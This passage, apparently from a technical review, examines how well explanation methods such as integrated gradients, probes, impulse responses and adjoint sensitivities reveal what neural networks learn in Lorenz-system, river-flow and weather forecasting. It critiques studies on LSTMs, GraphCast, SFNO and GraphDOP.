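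Combining outputs also loses information. The full set of Shapley values shows that most of y's importance comes from its effect on the forecast of z, but the coloured maps hide this because they add up the absolute scores for all three outputs. Adding up the outputs first and computing a single gradient, a common shortcut for large models, can be worse because effects with opposite signs cancel. At the lobe centre, the instantaneous effects of x on the three rates are −10, 1 and 8.49, which sum to only −0.51, although their absolute values sum to 19.5.

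Higgs and colleagues consider their summary fair because they examined the separate scores first. Examining each score is reasonable for a table with nine entries but much harder for a weather model with millions of inputs and outputs.

### How far the test extends

The Lorenz system is close to the best case for this kind of check. It has only three inputs, so an exact Shapley value requires only eight combinations of known and unknown inputs, and picking the most important input at random succeeds a third of the time. The check also covers only one trained network, and others that forecast equally well might have different sensitivities on the lobes. Training several networks from different starting weights would show how much these sensitivities vary.

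The harder requirement is knowing the equations exactly. If the network's sensitivities differ from those of the Lorenz equations, the network is wrong. Tangent-linear and adjoint versions of real weather models also exist, but those models only approximate the atmosphere, so a mismatch with an AI model could come from an error in either model.

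## River flow: finding snow and soil water in a network's memory

The Lorenz network received the complete state of its system, so Higgs and colleagues could explain every forecast in terms of three known numbers. A network that forecasts river flow usually receives only the weather. Much of next month's river water may already be lying on the mountains as snow or sitting in the soil, but the network is not given either amount. It has to infer them from past weather or find a substitute. Hydrologists have found numbers inside such networks that closely track snow and soil water, but they have much less evidence that the forecasts depend on those numbers.

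### How an LSTM carries a memory

Rainfall-runoff forecasting means predicting a river's discharge from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into it. Many hydrologists use a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the weather one day at a time, often for a whole year, and updates a list of numbers called the cell state:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the cell state on day t, and gₜ is new information that the network computes from that day's weather and its output from the day before. Each day the network also calculates three "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much new information is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory reaches the output hₜ. A final layer turns the last day's output into a flow forecast.

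The first equation also describes a leaky bucket. If the forget gate f stays at 0.99, 74% of today's contents remain after 30 days, but if it stays at 0.9, only 4% remain. A cell could therefore imitate a snowpack by keeping f near 1 in freezing weather and lowering it in a thaw. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) recommends LSTMs partly because snow builds up and melts over much longer periods than a rainstorm. But a cell doesn't have to behave like snow, since training corrects only the errors in the flow forecast.

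### How far back the weather matters

In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a small LSTM with ten memory cells for each of two American catchments. The first gets 56% of its precipitation in freezing weather, and the second has no snow. Each network received 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. They scored 0.76 and 0.72 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

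The team applied integrated gradients to the forecast for every day of the roughly 13-year test period. For each forecast, they added up the scores of the five variables on each past day, then found the earliest day on which this total changed by more than a small threshold. The forecast's reach is the number of days between that day and the forecast. Grouping the results by day of the year combined thousands of local explanations into a global one while keeping the seasons separate.

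In the snowy catchment, the reach was less than 20 days in late summer. It grew through the winter to 140–150 days in early April, stayed there until early June and then fell sharply. Kratzert and colleagues conclude that during the melt the network uses information from the entire winter. That fits early April, when a reach of 145 days goes back to mid-November, but by early June the same reach goes back only to mid-January. Covering all the snow since mid-November would then take a reach of about 205 days. The threshold may have hidden a weak influence from the early snow, or positive and negative scores may have cancelled when the team added them across variables.

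The reach also doesn't show what is storing the water. In the snow-free catchment, where the water must have been in the ground, the reach peaked at about 120 days during the wet season, not much less than in the snowy one.

Kratzert and colleagues therefore looked at the memory cells themselves. They had no measurements of snow or soil water, so they compared each cell with the stores in an established hydrological model of the same catchments. Several cells had correlations above 0.5 with the model's soil and groundwater stores, and in the snowy catchment some also tracked the snow. The correlations with groundwater were higher in the snow-free catchment, which makes little physical sense because groundwater supplies less of the flow there (44% against 66%). The paper offers no explanation, but the mismatch suggests that a cell's correlation with a store is a poor guide to how much the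 forecast relies on that store.

The team then traced the cell that best matched the snow back to its inputs, applying integrated gradients to the cell's value instead of the forecast. In the winter they plotted, precipitation pushed the value up and solar radiation pushed it down, and the inputs mattered only when temperatures were near or below freezing. The value began to rise in October and fell as the nights warmed above 0°C, which looks very much like the growth and melting of a snowpack.

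The score for solar radiation is less convincing than it looks, though. Kratzert and colleagues subtracted each variable's average before training, so their baseline of zeros probably represents the same average weather every day, with no seasons. Winter sunshine is weaker than the annual average, so a negative score in winter means that weak sunshine lowered the cell's value, which implies that stronger sunshine would have raised it. The negative score therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that sunshine was turning snow into vapour, which would give a positive score.

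### Probing the whole memory

A network can spread one quantity over many cells, so Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) searched the whole memory at once in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained a single LSTM on 669 British catchments, using daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). The network also received 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil type and land cover, but no data on snow or soil moisture.

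Their probe is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the cell state:

ŝ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆₄c₆₄ + b

They fitted a separate probe for snow and for soil water at each of four depths. Each probe used the same weights in every catchment. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset produced by running a land-surface model on past weather.

The median correlation across catchments was 0.85 for the top soil layer, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two, and 0.77 for the deepest. For snow it was 0.84, or about 71% of the variance (the paper says 84%, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation). The snow result covers only the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. When the team fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, its weights shrank to zero.

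The soil probes followed the rises and falls in each catchment's soil water but not its average wetness, because they used a single constant b for the whole country. Giving each catchment its own constant largely fixed this. A small neural network used as the probe also estimated average wetness better, so the memory contains that information, but not in a form that one weighted sum can extract.

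Input scores such as integrated gradients might show that January's precipitation raised an April forecast, but they can't show whether the network represented that water as snow or as soil moisture. A probe gives a daily estimate of each store, but only if hydrologists already have data on it.

### A leaky sum of rain resembles soil water

Lees and colleagues ran two controls, refitting the probe each time. In one, they tried to predict a catchment's soil water from the network's memory of a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days.

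| Soil layer | Correct place and time | Memory of another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

(The first column comes from the paper's appendix and differs slightly from the main results.)

The information is only partly specific to each place and time, although the paper takes the lower scores as evidence that it is specific. Based on the squared correlations, the wrong catchment's memory still explains roughly two-thirds as much variance as the right one's. British catchments share much of their weather and all of their seasons, so most of the probe's success doesn't depend on tracking a particular catchment.

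The probe's score fell a long way after the half-year time shift, so the memory must hold more about soil water than the time of year. If the probe had found only the annual cycle of wet winters and dry summers, the score would have stayed high. Shifting a smooth annual cycle by half a year just turns it upside down, and the refitted probe could turn it back by reversing its weights.

Neither control shows that the network had to learn anything about soil. Imagine soil that keeps 95% of its water from one day to the next, and a memory cell that keeps 90% of its contents. Both receive the same rain, which varies randomly from day to day. The correlation between two such leaky sums is

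√[(1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.90²)] / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.94

even though the soil takes twice as long as the cell to lose half its contents. With 64 cells that forget at different rates, a probe could come closer still. An LSTM with random weights also has cells that forget at different rates, so it might score well before any training.

Two quick controls would settle this. One is to fit the same probe to an untrained LSTM. The other is to fit it directly to running totals of rain and evaporation over the past week, month and season. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network than on both controls could count as evidence of learning. Subtracting the average for each day of the year from the soil data and the network's memory would also help, because the probe would then have to predict which years were unusually wet.

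The results also depend on the choice of target. ERA5-Land calculates soil water from weather, so the main results compare one function of the weather with another. Lees and colleagues also tried satellite estimates of surface moisture, which are more independent, and the median correlation fell to 0.64. ERA5-Land and the satellite estimates have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so much of that drop may be due to errors in the data rather than gaps in the network's memory.

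### Present in the memory or used in the forecast

Even a probe that passed all these controls would show only that the memory contains the information. Lees and colleagues argue that the forecast must use it, because training shaped the memory to reduce errors in flow. That argument applies to the memory as a whole, not to every combination of its 64 numbers that a probe can pick out.

The memory might also hold something else that rises and falls with soil water. De la Fuente, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *A HydroLSTM‐based machine‐learning approach to discovering regionalized representations of catchment dynamics*, found that the state of a modified LSTM tracks "potential" streamflow, which the output gate then corrects. Potential streamflow is presumably high when the soil is wet, so a soil-moisture probe would probably succeed on that network too.

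Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, used a simulated watershed in Minnesota, so they knew exactly how much soil water and snow it held. An LSTM trained only on weather and flow developed features that followed soil water and snow, but the snow feature faded much more gradually than the snow itself. The team then trained two more LSTMs to estimate soil water and snow, and gave these estimates to the flow forecaster. Its typical error fell from 0.72 to 0.50, which suggests that the original network either had not tracked soil water and snow accurately or had not made full use of that information.

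The most direct test is to change the stored quantity and see whether the forecast responds. If the probe reads 200 millimetres of snow on 1 April, one could adjust the memory until it reads 150, then rerun the spring with the same weather. If the forecast uses stored snow, total river flow over the melt season should fall by somewhat less than 50 millimetres, because some of the meltwater would have evaporated. The loss should come during thaws, not in a cold week beforehand. An equally large change to the memory that leaves the snow reading the same should have no such effect. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because the forecast might rely on a second copy of the snow information that the edit missed. Lees and colleagues point out that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, encourages it to store the same information twice.

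Changing the inputs is an easier way to test whether a network stores information about snow. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (Yokoo, 2021) gave hypothetical weather to an LSTM trained on a snow-dominated watershed, and the network still produced river flow without any precipitation. After a winter without precipitation, a network that relied on stored snow should forecast no spring flood because there would be no snow to melt, while a network that had only learned that rivers rise when April turns warm would still forecast one. But a year without any precipitation is far outside the training data, so halving the winter's snowfall would be a fairer test.

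### Rivers that rise in the heat

More recent work tests how the forecast responds to inputs instead of what the memory contains. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, extracted impulse responses from an LSTM for 672 North American catchments where it forecast well. An impulse response describes how a brief rise in one input changes the forecast flow over the following days.

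In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the forecast flow, even without rain. Where there is no snow to melt, warmth should reduce flow by increasing evaporation. In snow-dominated catchments, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration as a driver of snowmelt. That input measures how much water would evaporate and transpire if the supply were unlimited. It doesn't melt snow, but it rises in spring along with temperature.

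Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal confounding and training on a mixture of climates. For example, a network that has learned from snowy catchments that warmth brings meltwater might apply the same rule where there is no snow. The test itself could also cause part of the effect. Temperature and potential evapotranspiration normally rise together, so raising one alone may create an off-manifold input.

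A network could pass Lees and colleagues' probe test and still behave like this, because it can accurately estimate how much snow is on the ground without having learned a correct rule for melting it. Lees and colleagues conclude that their LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons", but a probe can't establish that. Their network covered Britain and used different data, so the North American results don't prove them wrong, but someone should measure its impulse responses before accepting the claim.

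*Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) proposes extracting impulse responses from measured rainfall and streamflow as well, with the same statistical method used for the network. This would help explain the network's odd temperature responses. If flow in the river also tends to rise after warm days, perhaps because warm spells there often follow wet ones, the network has learned a real correlation but responds as if warmth caused the rise. If flow does not tend to rise after warm days, the error comes from the network.

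The difference matters most for climate projections. In today's records, hot days tend to be sunny days with high evaporation. Greenhouse warming raises temperature without a matching rise in sunshine, so a network that treats temperature and sunshine as interchangeable can fit past data well but still predict poorly in a warmer climate. In warming experiments, LSTMs have sometimes predicted unrealistically large water losses.

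### Networks with built-in stores

Some hydrologists avoid probes by building the stores into the network. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) tested such a model at 50 catchments and concluded that it needs at least five stores to work everywhere, though fewer are enough in some catchments, such as those without snow. A user can read the amount of snow directly, and the model must use the stores because the flow comes out of them. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) found that networks of this kind matched or beat LSTMs in some catchments but were less consistent overall.

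A store with a physical name doesn't always behave physically, though. Many hybrid models use an LSTM to set the parameters of a conventional hydrological model. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) describes an experiment by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues in which the LSTM could change the parameters every day. Hybrids with a deliberately nonsensical arrangement of stores forecast about as well as a pure LSTM, so the LSTM must have been compensating for the bad physics. In such a model, the amount in the "snow" store may have little to do with actual snow.

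Poudel and Steinschneider found a similar problem with inputs. They replaced the catchment attributes in their hybrids with physically meaningless values, and the models still forecast new years well in catchments they had trained on. The attributes may have served mainly to identify each catchment. An input score that ranked soil type highly in such a model could be faithful to the model and still reveal nothing about soil. Even so, hybrids may be the better choice for climate projections. Poudel and Steinschneider cite a 2026 study by Bohl and colleagues, which found that hybrids generalise better to warmer conditions than conventional or purely data-driven models.

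### Combining local scores across a watershed

By combining local scores carefully, researchers can also infer something that no single input measures. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling*, used these scores to study hydrologic connectivity, the extent to which water can flow uninterrupted from the hillslopes to the stream. Connectivity is hard to measure because it is a property of the whole watershed, not of any one point.

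The researchers began with a physical simulation of a 12-day flow event in a steep watershed of 3.5 square kilometres in the Yangtze basin. They trained an LSTM to predict how fast water moves through the soil at each of 3,203 points, using rainfall, soil properties, and the soil moisture at that point and its neighbours. They scored the inputs with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, and then grouped the points by how their scores changed over time.

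The points fell into three groups that largely matched the stream channel, the riverbanks and the hillslopes. About two hours after the rain began, soil moisture suddenly became much more important for predicting sideways flow on the riverbanks, and the stream began to rise steeply at about the same time. Ye and colleagues interpret the jump as the moment when the watershed connected. Average soil moisture rose only gradually, and grouping the points by moisture or water speed didn't produce a comparable pattern, so the scores added something to the raw data.

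The evidence comes from one rainfall event, and the same simulation was used to train the network and to check the result. Maps of surface water from that simulation do show that the main channel was not fully connected until the scores jumped. But the scores could also jump when the riverbanks become saturated, whether or not they have connected to anything. Soil conducts water far more easily as it approaches saturation, so the same small change in moisture affects flow much more.

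The way researchers summarise local scores can determine whether a global pattern appears. In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) summarised SHAP scores for high-flow days in 5,203 catchments around the world. Each forecast had more than 5,000 scores for daily weather, snow and soil moisture. The researchers divided the preceding year into seven periods and recorded the signed total, absolute total, timing and concentration of each input's scores in each period. They then sorted the results into six types of event, with provisional labels such as "delayed snowmelt" and "convective flash flood".

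They then trained one network to identify the type of event from the LSTM's internal state, and another to reproduce the LSTM's forecast from the event type and the catchment's attributes. The reproduced forecasts had a median NSE of 0.70 against the LSTM's, which fell to 0.24 when they used simple totals over three broad periods instead. Much of the information was evidently in the timing and concentration, which an ordinary average would have lost.

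Levinkopf and colleagues take the score of 0.70 as evidence that the LSTM's decisions rely on these concepts. But a second network can reproduce a forecast without computing it in the same way, a problem that probes share. Their LSTM also received snow and soil moisture as inputs, so "delayed snowmelt" describes its response to a snow measurement rather than a store it inferred.

Ye and colleagues' interpretation is easier to test because they have a physical simulation. They could add an underground barrier that stops water from crossing the riverbanks but lets the soil there become just as wet, then retrain the network and recalculate the scores. The jump in the scores would be a sign of connection across the riverbanks if it disappeared, and a response to saturated soil if it remained.

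## Storm sensitivities: comparing AI weather models with physical models

For decades, meteorologists have used physical models to calculate which small changes in today's atmosphere would most alter a forecast. Researchers can now run the same calculation on an AI weather model and test the model by comparing its sensitivity map with the physical model's. The two maps are very similar for one Atlantic storm but differ greatly for one patch of jet stream.

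Forecasters often need to know only what a single storm is sensitive to. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) lists observation targeting among the uses of sensitivity maps. If tomorrow's storm depends heavily on moisture over one stretch of ocean, an aircraft should take measurements there today. An average over a thousand past storms would be a poor guide to where that aircraft should fly.

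### Why the gradient is an adjoint

Let x₀ be the state of the atmosphere now, xₜ the forecast state, and K one number calculated from the forecast, such as the average wind energy over a bay. Let M be the Jacobian of the whole forecast, which a tangent-linear model uses to carry small changes forward in time. The chain rule gives the sensitivity of K to every starting value at once:

∂K/∂x₀ = Mᵀ × ∂K/∂xₜ

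An adjoint model carries a sensitivity backward by multiplying it by Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns swapped. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) treats sensitivity analysis as the main use of adjoints and the basis for their other uses.

Neural-network software runs the backward calculation during training to compute how the error depends on the weights. With the weights held fixed, the same software can compute how the forecast depends on the inputs. An AI model's adjoint sensitivity is simply this gradient, as Higgs and colleagues point out. The model used for the Atlantic storm has 73 variables at about a million grid points, or some 76 million inputs. Changing them one at a time would take about 76 million forecasts, but the backward calculation took minutes on a single processor.

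A physical model's adjoint takes much more work to build than an AI model's gradient. Programmers have to linearise each part of the physical model, and they often simplify or leave out clouds and convection, which are highly nonlinear. For an AI model, software differentiates the whole network exactly, but the result is still a derivative, so it describes only small changes around one forecast. To study larger changes, one has to make a small change, recompute the gradient and repeat. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) are therefore misleading when they claim, in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, that AI gradients, unlike adjoints, are free of linear assumptions.

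### Cyclone Xynthia

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. Baño-Medina and colleagues studied a 36-hour forecast of the storm by SFNO, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in as its next input. SFNO learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a reanalysis) that blends observations with short forecasts from a physical model. The team calculated how the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They compared the result with a 2014 adjoint analysis by Doyle and others, which used a physical model called COAMPS.

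Both models' sensitivity maps showed a thin filament of moisture running from west of the Azores towards Portugal, inside a much broader moist band. The winds would strengthen with more moisture in the filament and weaken with more on either side of it. The maps for temperature and north–south wind also looked much the same in both models, including an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. Lengthening the forecast from 24 to 48 hours moved SFNO's sensitivities west, as expected in a region where weather travels east.

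Baño-Medina and colleagues describe the filament as about 40 km wide. The COAMPS maps come from a grid with 45 km spacing, and SFNO's grid points are up to 28 km apart, so neither model's maps can resolve the filament's width well. The maps do match in the filament's location and orientation. The team calls the comparison purely qualitative because the two models started from different data and use different variables, and it gives no score for the match.

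SFNO's low-level winds were also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, though the team knew of no physical reason for this. SFNO relied most on geopotential, which measures the height of each pressure level. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables, but SFNO receives it as a separate input. The temperature of the air between two pressure levels largely determines the distance between them, so the training data don't establish how much a network should rely on temperature and how much on geopotential. The two-step temperature series had the same ambiguity.

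To check the gradient, the team used it to construct a realistic change to the starting state, at most about 1°C in temperature and 1 m/s in wind. Adding this change raised the wind energy by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s², and subtracting it had nearly the opposite effect. Moving the change 20° west, away from the sensitive area, made almost no difference. These tests show that the gradient is faithful to SFNO, while the comparison with COAMPS gives evidence about the physics. A similar change in COAMPS had a similar effect on the winds but a larger one on surface pressure.

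Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, but Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the storm made up about 0.01% of the training samples. They are probably right, since SFNO was trained only to predict the weather correctly, not to get the sensitivities right. Repeating the comparison on a storm from after 2015, when the training data end, would show whether it matters.

### A disturbance in the jet stream

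Tian, Holdaway and Kleist reached a much less favourable result in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (2024), and published a journal paper on the same question in 2026. Data assimilation blends new observations into a model's starting state, and one common version of it needs an adjoint. The team tested GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for airflow with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. They used MPAS-A as the physical reference model.

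The test covered six hours on 1 January 2022 and a single point in the core of a jet stream. Running the models forward, the team changed the east–west wind at that point and followed the effect. In both GraphCast and MPAS-A a wave spread downstream, but in GraphCast a strong disturbance also stayed where it had started. Running backward, they calculated how the final temperature at the point depended on the atmosphere six hours earlier:

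| Sensitivity to earlier | GraphCast | MPAS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Only at the point itself | Wave pattern upstream |
| East–west wind | Similar upstream pattern, but noisier and with a spike at the point | Smooth upstream pattern |
| Humidity | Upstream pattern about ten times stronger, with a spike at the point | Weaker upstream pattern |

NeuralGCM's sensitivities showed sensible upstream patterns but also noise at various heights, especially in temperature. Tian and colleagues attribute the noise to the model's neural networks. A programming error probably didn't cause GraphCast's faults, because its forward and backward calculations agreed to 15 digits.

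The spike at the point may come from the way GraphCast works. It forecasts the change over six hours and adds that to the current state. Suppose the wind carries temperatures exactly one grid point east in that time, so the new temperature at point i is the old one at its western neighbour:

yᵢ = xᵢ₋₁

A network that starts from the current value could instead learn to subtract the local slope:

yᵢ = xᵢ − ½(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

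For a smooth wave 40 grid points long, the two rules differ by at most about 1.2% of the wave's amplitude, but their sensitivities are very different. The first rule depends only on the upstream neighbour, with a sensitivity of 1. The second has a sensitivity of 1 at the point itself, ½ upstream and −½ downstream. The rules are therefore hard to tell apart using smooth training data, but their outputs differ clearly when the input is a disturbance at a single grid point, which is off-manifold.

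If this is the cause, GraphCast would respond much more realistically to a disturbance hundreds of kilometres wide, and Tian and colleagues could easily add one to their test. The fault would still matter for their purpose, because they warn that assimilating one observation with GraphCast's adjoint could improve the fit at that location while disrupting the forecast elsewhere.

The tenfold gap in sensitivity to humidity is weaker evidence. MPAS-A's adjoint covers only the large-scale flow and leaves out convection and radiation, so it misses some of the ways moisture affects temperature. GraphCast's strongest humidity signals also lay mostly above the 250-hectopascal level, roughly 10 km up. A kilogram of air there holds at most a few hundredths of a gram of water, so a sensitivity per gram describes a change that could never happen. Multiplying each sensitivity by the normal variation in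 humidity at that height would show whether the gap matters.

The Xynthia result doesn't contradict this one. Baño-Medina and colleagues used a different AI model and explained an average over roughly 500 grid points, which smooths out noise from individual points. Their physical reference also included moist processes. Running GraphCast on Xynthia and SFNO on the jet stream would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

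### Correcting the starting state

A gradient of the forecast error indicates how to change the starting state to reduce that error. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this repeatedly with GraphCast:

new start = old start − η × ∂(error)/∂(start)

Here η is the step size. They started the forecast from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere, compared the result with ERA5 data for the same period, adjusted the initial conditions and ran it again. They fitted the first two days, then extended the period in stages, because the gradient becomes harder to follow over longer forecasts.

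Researchers corrected 732 starting states, two for each day of 2020. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set fitted over 32 days, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, about twice the usual limit. The method requires data on the later weather, so it can't improve a live forecast.

The corrections might repair errors in ERA5, or they might offset GraphCast's own faults. Their typical size is plausible for errors in weather data. On average, they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Vonich and Hakim cite weather-balloon evidence that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. However, adding only the average correction to each forecast's initial conditions reduced the error by 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from corrections specific to each date.

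Repeating the procedure on twelve cases with a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, produced improvements that were at least as large. This rules out an effect peculiar to ERA5. It also shows that the procedure can fit GraphCast to whichever reanalysis is used, which is a reason for caution.

Applying the corrections to a second model is a better test, because corrections that repair the data should help any good model. Vonich and Hakim (2024) had tried this on one event, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. GraphCast's corrections improved the forecasts of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, about as much as GraphCast's own, which suggested that model error played little part. Across 732 cases, however, the corrections reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, its best result, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse.

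GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, but Pangu-Weather accepts only one of them, lacks some of GraphCast's variables, and uses a finer grid. Because of these disadvantages, the gap overstates how much of the correction is specific to GraphCast. But they also applied to the heatwave, so they can't explain why that case looked so much better.

### Using the second model as a referee

In their next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they fitted a small correction to its weights. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for correcting the starting state and 80% for doing both. An adjustment with only 1,536 free parameters, about 0.004% of the number of weights in GraphCast, reduced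 the error at day ten by 71%. Getting a good fit to known weather by correcting the starting state is therefore very weak evidence that the starting data were wrong.

Meteorologists had the same problem with physical models. Vonich and Hakim describe 2005 work by Isaksen and colleagues in which different measures of forecast error led to very different corrections with similar benefits. Many of those corrections also made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

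Vonich and Hakim used a second model, Pangu-Weather, to separate the two kinds of error. At each step, they considered a change to the starting state and a change to GraphCast's weights. They kept the change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they changed the weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days for the height of the 500-hectopascal level, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

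| Correction applied | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without a referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with a referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and weights, with a referee | 75% | not applicable |

The referee removed more than half of GraphCast's benefit from the corrected start, and the changes in weights restored most of it. Much of the original correction therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's faults rather than fixing errors in ERA5. But the changes in weights aren't a clean estimate of those faults, because without the corrected start they reduced the error by 7% on the first day and increased it by 9% on the fifth.

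Pangu-Weather's 21% is also less independent than it looks, because the procedure kept only changes that improved its forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height on those dates, and the table scores it on the same forecasts. A third model that wasn't used to choose the corrections would give a fairer test. Vonich and Hakim recommend using more models and independent observations, since two models trained on ERA5 may share its errors. They also now doubt whether their 30-day forecasts show that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

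### A model trained on observations

GraphDOP, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns directly from satellite and ground observations instead of reanalysis, and predicts future observations. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) calculated how the model's 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on satellite readings. The sensitivities were small early in training, but by the end they formed a clear pattern, strongest to the west, where the island's weather comes from. This change shows that the pattern came from learning rather than from the network's design alone. The British river study lacked a comparison of this kind.

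The team also examined a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022. The one-day forecast of surface pressure depended mainly on water-vapour readings just west of Ireland, near the storm. For the two- and three-day forecasts, the sensitive area lay further west, around earlier low-pressure systems. Laloyaux and colleagues take this as a sign that GraphDOP tracks weather systems, though they call part of their interpretation speculative. Any model that moves weather east should show this westward shift, so it is a fairly easy test. Matching the sensitivity map from a physical model's adjoint for the same storm would be a harder one, but the team didn't make that comparison.

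For a broader view, they calculated how much each observation changed the forecast error, using a method that weather centres have applied to physical models for decades:

impactᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ½ [∂e/∂xᵢ at x′ + ∂e/∂xᵢ at x]

Here e is the forecast error, x is the set of actual observations, and x′ is the set GraphDOP's previous forecast predicted. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees warmer than predicted, and the gradient of the error is −0.3 per degree at x′ and −0.1 at x. The average gradient is −0.2, so the impact is 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4, which means the reading reduced the error by 0.4. This is integrated gradients with the average gradient estimated from the two ends of the path. The baseline, x′, has a clear meaning because it is a forecast of the same observations.

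Laloyaux and colleagues averaged these impacts over January and February 2023. Most types of observation reduced the 12-hour error, but two satellite channels that mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere increased it. Surface-pressure readings from remote oceans helped more than readings from Europe or the United States, as they do in physical systems. In one-day forecasts of temperatures around Antarctica, weather balloons mattered slightly more than the leading satellite channel, but in four-day forecasts they mattered much less.

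Signed averages work better here than for ordinary attributions. A negative score always means that an observation helped, so the average gives the net benefit even when helpful and harmful effects cancel. But the score depends on the model's faults as well as the observation's quality. GraphDOP runs slightly too cold over northern Canada, so an accurate cold reading there can reinforce the bias and appear harmful. Removing a type of observation and rerunning the forecasts would test its overall value more directly, but the team hasn't yet done this.

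### From one storm to many

The match for Xynthia shows that a network can learn realistic sensitivities without being trained on them, but not how often this happens. In the Lorenz system, one network's agreement with the physics varied widely between states, and the weather has far more kinds of state than that three-equation system. The heatwave result is another reason for caution, because it looked general in one case but mostly disappeared across 732 cases.

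*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) compared disturbances in the core of a tropical cyclone, in its surroundings and farther away. The area that most affected the storm's track varied among the three cyclones studied. Averaging signed sensitivities over many storms could therefore give values close to zero.

*Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) includes a case study of Hurricane Ian and also averages the size of the sensitivities over a test dataset, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. This average shows where errors in the starting state tend to matter most, but not whether the model's response has the right sign.

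A better global test would score each storm before averaging. For each of several hundred storms, researchers could give a physical model and an AI model the same starting data, explain the same forecast quantity and measure how similar the two sensitivity maps are. They should also compare each AI map with the physical map for a different storm, shifted to the same position. Any two Atlantic storms probably depend on moist air to their southwest, so even maps of different storms would be somewhat similar. Only the additional similarity between maps of the same storm would show that the AI model had captured that storm's particular dynamics.

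Another approach is to find the small disturbance to the starting state that grows most over the forecast, which doesn't require choosing a storm or target. The growth of a disturbance v is |Mv|/|v|, the ratio of its final size to its initial size. To find the fastest-growing one, researchers run a random pattern forward with M and back with Mᵀ, rescale it, and repeat until the pattern stops changing. They could do this for both models on many dates and compare the shapes and growth rates of the leading patterns. Both models would need the same measure of size, because giving a degree of temperature more weight relative to a metre per second of wind can change which pattern grows most.

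This would also test Penny's broader criticism, made in a talk, that models such as GraphCast have a "dead" Jacobian because training them to minimise average error makes them suppress growing disturbances. Vonich and Hakim's results suggest that this criticism is overstated. When they added faint random noise to GraphCast's starting state, the resulting differences in the forecast shrank at first but then doubled about once a day from the third day onwards. GraphCast does amplify some disturbances, but this experiment cannot show whether the atmosphere amplifies the same ones.

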